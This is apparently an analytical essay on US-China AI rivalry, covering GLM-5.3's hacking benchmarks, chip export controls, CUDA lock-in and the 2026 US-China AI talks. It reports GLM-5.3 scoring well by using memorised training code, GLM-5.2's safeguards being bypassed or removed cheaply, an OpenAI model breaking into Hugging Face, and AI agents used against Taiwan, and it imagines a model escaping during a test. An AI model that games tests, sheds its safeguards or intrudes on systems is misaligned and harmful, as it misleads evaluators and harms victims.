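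Memory affected another test more directly. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but this won't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had also seen closed models do this, so the problem makes all such scores less reliable, not only those of Chinese models.

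Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-step attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

GLM-5.3 also trails closed models in a broader comparison. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry used Epoch AI's index of many security benchmarks and found that the model matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

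By December 2026, a Chinese model had roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit known flaws in one important program. The evidence that it had matched Mythos Preview at hacking in general is much weaker. On ExploitBench, the American head start lasted a little over four months between the two models' announcements, or between four and five months until anyone could download the Chinese model's weights. American developers were still ahead at the end of that time because they had released better models.

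In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. That fits the ExploitBench results but not Epoch AI's index. The committees took their comparison with Mythos Preview from an American AI developer, evidently Anthropic, so it is not a second, independent judgement that the two models were equal.

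### After the weights were public

Patel had mainly worried about a Chinese company or government agency having a powerful model. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, criminals everywhere got the model too. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, and the House committees said that anyone could remove them entirely for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Hackers on Russian-language forums had already been discussing how easy it was to get around the safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

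Attackers don't always need the best model. The House committees describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If attackers can get into banks this way, an American lead in the most advanced models protects only organisations that are already fairly well defended.

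Defenders got GLM-5.3 as well, which supports what Huang had said about open models. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it said it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Some of these may be minor or duplicate earlier reports, but the list suggests that Glasswing had left many flaws undiscovered after four months. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to strengthen its defences after an OpenAI model broke into its systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia had started an alliance to promote open models for security work.

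### What the lag shows about chips

Whether a short lag supports Huang's claim that China already had enough compute depends partly on which chips the Chinese developers used, and little about this is public. Z.ai has said it trained some of its models on Huawei chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used for GLM-5.3. Moonshot still seems to keep its Nvidia chips for its most important training, so it probably trained Kimi K3 on American hardware. GLM-5.3 would be very good evidence for Huang's claim that China could make what it needed if Z.ai trained it entirely on Huawei chips, but an example of what Patel feared if Z.ai used Nvidia chips.

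How Z.ai improved the model is better documented. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Z.ai kept the underlying model from GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that developers do after the first, long stage. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), this included letting the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. The model's ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months.

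Huang could reasonably point out that Z.ai did this without training a new model from scratch. But practice also uses compute, because the model has to make many attempts, and the developer then adjusts its parameters to make the successful ones more likely. "Scaling" means doing more of this training, and a developer with more chips can run more attempts. Patel could therefore cite the same result as evidence that more compute helps.

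The measured lag is much shorter than the 12 to 27 months that the rough formula based on each country's total compute predicted. By that formula, doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by six to eight months. That is more than most of the lags AISI measured, so China would move ahead, which is hard to believe. Total compute must therefore be a poor guide to how quickly one developer can follow another. The measured lag is also shorter than the real one when American companies test or withhold a model before announcing it, as they sometimes do.

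Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 can hardly explain why the gap narrowed, because Nvidia had not sold any to China by late April, less than two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. American controls didn't stop Chinese developers from matching earlier American models. The controls may still have slowed them, but nobody knows how long the lag would have been if China had been able to buy as many chips as it wanted.

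### Copying from American models

Chinese developers may also have saved time by copying. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets examples of good reasoning and working code without having to discover how to produce them.

The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities taken from American models. They cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, to collect the American models' answers. The committees had also consulted American AI companies, which have a commercial reason to blame copying for the success of cheaper rivals. The evidence that copying happened seems fairly strong, but it is much harder to say how much of the progress came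 from copying.

A White House memorandum of 23 April said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on certain benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. His example was the hacking ability of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

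GLM-5.3's results are hard to explain by copying alone. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, so Z.ai could not easily have collected its answers in bulk. Anyone could pay to use Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.3 beat it by a wide margin in the Japanese test, which a model that merely imitated Opus 4.8 would probably not have done. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which outperformed GLM-5.3 at writing exploits in Z.ai's own tests, are more plausible sources, although their safeguards would have made it harder to collect examples of hacking.

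A model can also learn to write exploits through practice, without copying another model, because a program can automatically check whether an exploit works. Copying may have mattered more earlier, by making Z.ai's models good enough at programming to benefit from that practice.

If copying American models did save Chinese developers much time, the length of the head start depends on who can use those models as well as on who can buy American chips. Chip controls do not stop anyone from collecting a model's answers, though a developer still needs compute to train on them. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic would then have helped protect the head start in a way Patel did not mention, because Chinese developers could not easily copy a model they could not use.

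## Whether selling chips keeps the world on American technology

Huang's case for selling chips to China depended on the claim that the sales would, in time, make American technology the standard in other countries too. He described the reasoning in pieces throughout the interview. In his account, if Nvidia sells chips in China, developers there keep writing software for them using CUDA, so the models they publish run best on American hardware. People in other countries download those models because they are free, and buy the hardware that suits them.

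Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers were in China and that the United States should not give them up. He feared a split in which open models ran only on foreign chips and closed models ran on American ones. He predicted that in a few years, when the United States wanted to export its technology to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, it would regret having given up the Chinese market.

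Washington doesn't fully control whether Nvidia can sell chips in China, because Beijing had not let Chinese companies buy the H200. By the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that the company's Ascend chips had outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

### The five-layer cake

Patel was prepared to give up chip sales in China to protect America's lead in models. Huang disagreed because he thought America had to win at every layer of the industry, from energy to applications. In his view, a lead in models would not protect the chip layer if Chinese chipmakers could grow unchallenged at home. He also thought applications mattered more than models, because people benefit from AI by using it.

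ChinaTalk examined each layer and concluded that only Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, would gain commercially from chip exports to China. It expressed surprise that more of the American industry had not supported limits on those exports.

That seems to overlook some companies in the application layer. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House committees' November report. If Nvidia's chips help Moonshot publish a better model, Anysphere can benefit, while American model developers face a stronger competitor that gives its product away. The layers of Huang's cake therefore have conflicting interests, and the metaphor doesn't show how to weigh those interests against a security risk.

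### The cost of changing chips

The second step in Huang's argument depends on how hard it is to move a model from one kind of chip to another. A model's parameters are numbers, so any accelerator with enough memory can hold them. The difficulty is in the software that does the arithmetic. Engineers write small programs called *kernels* to make a single operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, run as fast as possible on a particular chip. Most developers never write kernels themselves and instead describe their model in a framework such as PyTorch, which selects suitable kernels for the chip it is running on.

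Moving a model to a new chip is fairly easy if the model uses only standard operations and the chip has good kernels for them. It takes more work if the model uses an unusual operation or stores its parameters in a number format the chip can't process directly. Engineers then have to write new kernels, check that the answers are still right, and tune the system until it runs at a reasonable speed.

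Huang gave two reasons why developers start with CUDA. Several hundred million Nvidia graphics processors are in use, including in every major cloud, so software written for them runs almost anywhere. CUDA is also thoroughly tested, so when a program fails, its developer can usually assume the mistake is in their own code, not Nvidia's.

Patel said that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from five huge cloud companies, which can afford to write their own kernels. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. This shows that a rich developer can switch, but Anthropic can spread the cost of switching over the equivalent of a million chips. Huang told Patel to think instead about customers in the Middle East and the global south, who would use whatever worked "out of the box". A ministry buying a few hundred chips is unlikely to hire a team of kernel engineers.

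However, the ministry may not need one. Once somebody writes a good kernel, everyone who downloads the software can use it, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to write one for a popular Chinese model. Patel suggested that Nvidia's engineers could also distil a Chinese model into one better suited to its chips. Huang answered that AI was "more than kernel optimization", but he didn't explain what else would stop them.

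Training is harder to move to different chips than inference, as DeepSeek found when it tried to use Huawei's. Huang's argument is mostly about inference, since most people who download a finished model only want to run it.

Near the end of the segment, Patel raised what was probably his best objection. For Chinese chips to set the standard abroad, he said, Chinese models would have to suit them so well that they ran better on an old 7nm chip than on Nvidia's newest one. A rough calculation shows how much speed a model would have to lose on Nvidia's chips before a buyer got better value from Huawei's:

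break-even loss = 1 − (Nvidia's price ÷ Huawei's price) ÷ (Nvidia's speed ÷ Huawei's speed)

The table uses Cunningham's estimate that Nvidia's GB300 does three to five times as much inference work as one of Huawei's recent chips. The prices are hypothetical.

| Price of the Nvidia chip | Break-even loss if it is 3 times as fast | Break-even loss if it is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Huawei's | 67% | 80% |
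| Twice Huawei's | 33% | 60% |
| Four times Huawei's | none: Huawei's is already better value | 20% |

At similar prices, Huawei's chip would be the better buy only if a model ran extremely badly on Nvidia's. Shared kernels make that unlikely for any popular model. Huawei could still win customers by selling its chips cheaply, but it could do that whichever chips Chinese developers used. The calculation also leaves out electricity, which would probably favour Nvidia.

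### Chinese models on Huawei's chips

Huang had dreaded DeepSeek coming out on Huawei's chips first, and something close to that has happened. DeepSeek has released a model tailored for those chips and plans to use them in its new data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company wanted its chips to run every AI model, in China and abroad.

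Chinese developers have not abandoned Nvidia. In April a reader of ChinaTalk claimed that DeepSeek was training its V4 model entirely without CUDA. Five months later The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still trained their models largely on Nvidia's chips but used more Chinese chips to run them. These laboratories kept using American technology for training even though Nvidia was legally selling almost nothing to China.

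Huang blamed American policy for the move to Huawei, saying it had sped up China's chip industry and forced Chinese developers to concentrate on domestic designs. That is probably partly true, since a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to get Huawei's working. But Beijing also has its own reasons to want self-sufficiency, and DeepSeek was planning its Huawei data centre when American rules already allowed licences for the H200.

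### How far the models and chips have spread

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. They made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download the same model many times or delete it after trying it once.

The companies that the committees investigated show more clearly how people use the models. An Airbnb assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the company uses another Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, though it counted any that cost at least $5,000 to run.

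Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, almost certainly on American chips, since Washington has warned that using Huawei's 910C anywhere could break US export rules. Huang was therefore right that popular Chinese models run on American hardware. He thought this would end if Nvidia lost the Chinese market, but if Alibaba switched chips, a company like Airbnb would have no obvious reason to do the same.

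DoorDash's experience also suggests that lock-in varies a lot. The company said that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. These estimates cover changing the model, not the chip it runs on.

Huawei had much less success abroad with its chips:

| Where | What Huawei offered or considered | Result |
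|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand of its second-best chips | No completed deal |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Studying whether to deploy Ascend chips | No announced sale |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 chips for government data centres | The deal went to the United States |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | 910C chips for a $494 million national project | The government was leaning towards Huawei but had signed nothing |

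Stan (2026) reports the early attempts and the Egyptian offer in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, and Patrick (2026) reports the Latin American plan in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

The Egyptian order was for about 0.13% of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Stan estimated that together they would be about as capable as a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. Even such a small sale, if completed, would have shown that foreign customers wanted the chips and that Huawei could supply them. Supply has been the harder part, because Huawei can't meet demand at home. It recently raised the price of its 950DT by 60%, which also makes it less likely that large numbers of cheap Chinese chips will reach other countries soon.

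The State Department took the Egyptian bid seriously enough to start assembling a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that American companies won the deal with the Egyptian government. They did so in a year when Nvidia was selling hardly anything in China. This is only one case, but it suggests that American companies can win customers elsewhere without first winning Chinese developers.

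Malaysia is better evidence for Huang's argument. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that if the country goes ahead with Huawei chips, it will be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators over American ones. However, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Bloomberg, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the government's stated aim as greater control over national data. That is a different motive from wanting chips that suit Chinese models.

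American policy may also have made Huawei more attractive. *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil* (Tanner) describes a new export rule that aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries (Tanner, *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*). A government that can't count on American deliveries has good reason to want a second supplier. This supports Huang's complaint that controls can lose America foreign markets, but these markets are outside China, and Washington could treat them more generously without allowing more sales to Chinese companies.

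### x86, Tesla and the lost telecoms industry

Both men relied on precedents, and Huang's best was x86, the processor design that Intel introduced in 1978 and that most laptops and servers still use. Software companies usually sell programs already translated into x86 instructions, so a customer's old programs may not work on another kind of processor. AI models are easier to move because developers publish the parameters, and a framework translates the calculation for each chip. Even x86 never did well in phones, where ARM's designs took over, and Apple moved its Macs away from it after 2020.

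ARM is an awkward example for Huang. Its designs have lasted, but ARM mostly licenses them to other companies. Huawei has used them to make its own processors, so China kept using the designs without having to keep buying foreign chips.

Patel's examples were Tesla and the iPhone. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai, but Chinese companies such as BYD still overtook it in China. Huang was right that a driver can change brands more easily than a programmer can change platforms, so Tesla's experience is weak evidence about CUDA. But it does show that selling an excellent product in China doesn't stop local rivals from improving.

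The iPhone is a closer comparison because its owners also invest in software. But it supports Patel's argument less than he suggested, since Apple still sells tens of millions of phones a year in China. Lock-in is weaker there partly because people do so much in WeChat, which works on any brand of phone. PyTorch similarly weakens lock-in for chips, because developers can use the same framework whichever chip they run it on.

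Huang's most serious charge was that policies like the one Patel was defending had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, until "we don't control our own telecommunications anymore." He was largely right about the outcome. American mobile carriers buy most of their radio equipment from three foreign companies, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

The dates don't fit his explanation well. Lucent, the biggest American manufacturer, had sold equipment in China for years, but it still suffered enormous losses after the telecoms crash of 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Motorola agreed to sell most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee didn't warn about Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE until 2012, and the toughest American restrictions on Huawei began in 2019.

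Other policies may have hurt American manufacturers more. European governments backed a single mobile standard, GSM, while American carriers used several incompatible ones, so American manufacturers had a smaller home market for each standard. The example supports Huang's view that standards matter, but it has little to do with refusing to sell to an adversary.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee drew a different lesson from the same industry. They expect cheap Chinese models to spread as Huawei and ZTE equipment did. They wrote that small, mostly rural American carriers kept buying that equipment after the 2012 warning because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' account suggests that Huawei won these customers on price, which is a problem for Huang if Chinese chips become cheap and plentiful.

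### Whether Huang contradicted himself

Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's if China would do exactly the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have.

Both claims can be true if they concern different buyers. A company answering millions of questions a day cares what each answer costs, so it would choose Nvidia. A government agency that wanted one hacking model could buy twice as many worse chips and still train it. On this reading, Nvidia's sales affect who wins the commercial market but hardly affect whether China can train its first Mythos-class model.

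The reading doesn't hold for the number of copies China could run, because Huawei's shortages leave buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips with less compute, not just a different supplier. The reading also doesn't cover when the agency would get its model.

Smith thought Patel clearly won the debate. In his view, Huang contradicted himself and brushed aside some of Patel's most important points, though he also had some important points of his own that he put badly. Smith found Patel's argument coherent but not a "slam-dunk", because it relied on many assumptions. He also criticised Huang for ignoring the controls on chipmaking equipment. Smith thought people were debating chip sales only because those controls had worked, presumably meaning that China would need Nvidia much less if its factories had EUV machines.

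Patel's argument had a similar problem, which Huang never pointed out. Patel said that Huawei was too far behind to replace Nvidia's chips, but also that Chinese companies would eventually push Nvidia out, as they had done to foreign carmakers. The two claims are consistent if the first is about the next few years and the second is about the long run. But if Nvidia will eventually lose the market, the benefit Huang promised is temporary, and America would be accepting a security risk to delay that loss.

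### The best case for selling

The best argument for selling chips to China is that export controls would push developers to switch to Huawei, and they only have to go through the difficulty of switching once. Few Chinese engineers want to spend months struggling with Huawei's software while they can buy Nvidia's chips, so its faults remain. Export controls would leave thousands of them with no choice but to use Huawei's chips, and every fault they reported would help Huawei fix the software. Once it worked well, they would have little reason to go back to Nvidia.

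This version of the argument doesn't depend on extra compute being harmless. It also explains how Chinese developers might leave CUDA for good even though it is hard to leave. Even Miessler, one of Huang's critics, accepted the general point about keeping a competitor reliant on American technology.

Some of the best support for Huang's claim that selling chips keeps the world on American technology comes from people who oppose his policy. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which suggests that at least some Chinese planners believe in lock-in as much as Huang does.

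But Nvidia would have to sell a great many chips to get this benefit. To supply even half of the compute that it and Huawei added in China in 2026, it would have to match Huawei's expected output by selling about 880,000 H200s. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so nearly all of those chips would add to China's total, raising it from about 2.9 million H100-equivalents to about 3.8 million, or by roughly 30%. A much smaller sale would carry less risk, but it would leave most Chinese developers with the same reasons to learn Huawei's software.

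America could also try to spread its technology without relying on China. The House committees recommended building an American open-weight AI programme, and other countries could run its models on American chips from the start. American open-weight models would have to catch up with Chinese ones, though. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American one came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

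## Huang's proposal that the US and China agree on what AI may not be used for

Huang's most direct answer to Patel's worry about misuse was that dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers was "probably the safest thing to do". He also wanted the US, Chinese and other governments to agree on what not to use AI for, and developers to build an open ecosystem of defensive AI around the most powerful models.

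Huang was right that the two sides were hardly talking. In April 2026 the Trump administration had not yet held official talks with China on AI. The Biden administration had held one round, in Geneva in May 2024.

American companies can build defensive AI without Beijing's consent, sometimes from Chinese open models, as Hugging Face did. Working on it with China is harder. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. An American researcher who warns a Chinese company about an unpatched flaw may therefore be telling the Chinese government too.

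### What a ban on misuse would need

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, so a ban on models that can hack would also take them away from defenders. An agreement would therefore have to restrict how people use the models. But the US and China spy on each other's networks, and neither is likely to promise to stop.

The United States and China might agree not to attack hospitals or power grids, and on paper they more or less have. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including both of them, agreed that governments should not use cyber operations to damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Hackers who have access to a power company's network but haven't yet damaged anything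 could also use that access for spying, so a ban on such access would forbid a good deal of ordinary espionage.

It would also be hard to catch anyone who broke the ban. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is running a hacking model or answering customers' questions. Other countries usually learn of an attack from the victim's network, and may still not learn who was responsible. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in early July, in which up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 government systems, breaking into at least 85 accounts and copying more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company that analysed the attack could not work out which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit.

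A company that runs a model on its own servers can see more of how people use it. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in September 2026, Anthropic said a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic would probably have seen nothing if the group had downloaded and run an open-weight model. The case also shows that a government could keep its promise while its citizens did what the ban was meant to prevent.

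Finally, breaking the ban has to cost something. Roughly speaking, a government has a reason to comply if

gain from breaking the ban < chance of being caught × penalty

If victims can prove who attacked them only one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter an attack. AI probably raises the penalty needed, since a government with many copies of a capable model can gain more from hacking.

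Recent penalties have been slow and fairly mild. Lee describes a group of contractors whose clients included the Chinese army and Ministry of State Security. The group was active from May 2018 until June 2026, when it scanned an American election system and failed to get in. The Justice Department seized the internet domains of its scanning and relay systems in August, a month before Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit.

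### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The two countries have tried something like Huang's proposal before. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a hotline.

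The agreement did not cover spying for government purposes. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the agreement would not have forbidden that. Its narrow scope made it possible to sign but also made a breach harder to prove, because the theft of a jet engine design looks the same whether the thief wants it for the air force or for an airliner.

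Chinese hacking of companies did fall. In its 2016 report *Redline Drawn*, the American security company FireEye found that monthly break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. It thought reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure and American pressure had played a part. It also warned that the remaining attacks might be more skilful, in which case some of the apparent decline came from hackers getting better at hiding.

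The hacking never stopped altogether. CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into the networks of American technology and pharmaceutical companies during the agreement's first three weeks, starting the day after it was announced. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the Justice Department charged two hackers and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets.

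The agreement probably helped for a year or two, adding to a decline that had already begun, and it took about three years for American officials to say clearly that China was breaking it. That is better than critics who called Huang naive might expect. But Obama also applied pressure alongside dialogue. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies in the weeks before the summit. A senior Chinese security official flew to Washington to negotiate about two weeks before the summit.

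An agreement on AI hacking would be harder to monitor. FireEye could count each group's break-ins partly because hackers reuse their tools and servers, and a model that writes new tools for each target would leave fewer clues. Even temporary compliance would be useful, since it would give defenders time to patch software. Two years of compliance would be far longer than the four to five months' head start that American developers had in exploiting known browser flaws.

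### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI began soon after the interview, though nothing suggests that Huang caused them. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both countries' statements also promised a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that they meant different things by it. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The two governments could easily agree to prevent "misuse" of AI and interpret that word differently too.

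US and Chinese officials held the first round of the AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count.

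The governments left that for the next round, due in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that there had been too little time to settle details in September. The account expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a major risk, how quickly each must report an incident, and what should happen if one fails to report. These topics are quite close to the problems of defining, detecting and punishing a breach. But its examples are accidents in which models go out of control or escape, whereas Patel was worried about an attack that somebody orders.

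According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar account of the American aims, which included exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

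Rules about releasing models might prevent more misuse than a promise not to hack, because breaches would be much easier to see. Anyone can tell when a company has published a model's weights, and outsiders can then test what the model does. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and an agreement could require a longer delay or independent testing before release. Such an agreement would do nothing about models that a government keeps to itself.

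When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge is the closest the two countries have come to ruling out a use of AI, but it would hardly limit hacking. An officer could approve an attack by a million AI agents without breaking it. Bessent also spoke of "major" military operations, which probably don't include stealing data from a company.

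The governments' 2026 agreement is therefore useful mostly for a different danger from the one Patel raised. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had launched an attack could give the same one.

### How China reacted to Mythos

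Some influential people in China saw Mythos much as Patel did, except that they saw the US as the threat. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing in June, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). He said the model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper. He thought Project Glasswing was a clever move, but complained that American organisations could now use Mythos to scan China's systems while China could not even look at the model. He concluded that China needed its own version as a deterrent.

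Zhou sells security software, so he had a commercial reason to alarm his audience. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A country can show that it has a nuclear weapon without making the weapon useless, but if it reveals a zero-day, the other side can patch the flaw. The country could still demonstrate that it had a model able to find more zero-days, and GLM-5.3 was more or less such a demonstration two months later.

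If Zhou's view is common in Beijing, China is unlikely to give up building such models, so an agreement would have to cover how it used them. China would probably want access to American defensive programmes, or at least early warning of flaws in software that Chinese hospitals and banks use. The United States could offer that without selling any chips, but Chinese intelligence might exploit the flaws before users had installed the patches.

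The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave a more official warning in September in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries could now find large numbers of flaws and carry out complex attacks automatically, and that this threatened China's critical infrastructure. Martin reports that Chen neither accused anyone of using either model against China nor mentioned China's own hacking.

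This is fairly good evidence for Huang's view that the two countries have something to talk about, because the head of China's main civilian intelligence service described much the same danger as Patel. The day after Chen's article, the regulator also published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists "loss of control" among the core risks. But the first of Chen's six risks was political security, which includes the use of AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. If Beijing wanted to forbid that in return for a ban on attacking power grids, no American government could easily agree, because American law protects much political speech that China censors.

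Chen also criticised foreign export controls. Selling China more chips would deal with that complaint, but not with his fear of American models.

### Whether talks can replace limits on sales

Huang did not mention any limit on China's chip supply in his answer about hacking, but he also did not say outright that dialogue should replace limits on chip sales. He accepted some limits, since he wanted America to have the newest chips first, so he and Patel disagreed about how strict the limits should be.

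Huang's concern that treating China as an enemy would make talks harder is worth taking seriously. On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports. Chinese commentators have also argued that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026).

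But the restrictions did not prevent talks. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, including those on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The restrictions may still have made China less willing to agree to anything demanding, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought they would test the improvement in relations.

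Limits could also give the United States something to bargain with, as the threat of sanctions did in 2015. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations, so officials could in principle offer chips in return for promises about hacking. The H200 is probably not worth much in such a deal. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips. Beijing might concede more for Blackwell chips or advanced chipmaking equipment, but those would also increase its computing power the most.

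Timing is also a problem, because China could break a promise the day after making it, and the United States can't take back chips it has already delivered. The United States could sell the chips in yearly batches and stop if China misbehaved, but it would need to notice quickly. After the 2015 agreement, that took about three years, by which time a chip from the first batch would have done much of its useful work.

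Huang's proposal looks better now that Chinese developers have models close to Mythos Preview in at least some respects. Refusing to sell chips can't take those models away, but an agreement might affect how the Chinese government uses them. Talks also have some value even without an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that talks give Washington a better idea of China's advances and weaknesses. Neither talks nor an agreement requires selling China more chips. Limits on sales can reduce how many copies of the models China runs even if it breaks its word, while an agreement on use depends on trust, and neither government has much. Bessent, who was leading the American side of the talks, still called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

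## What law and voluntary commitments require of a chip seller

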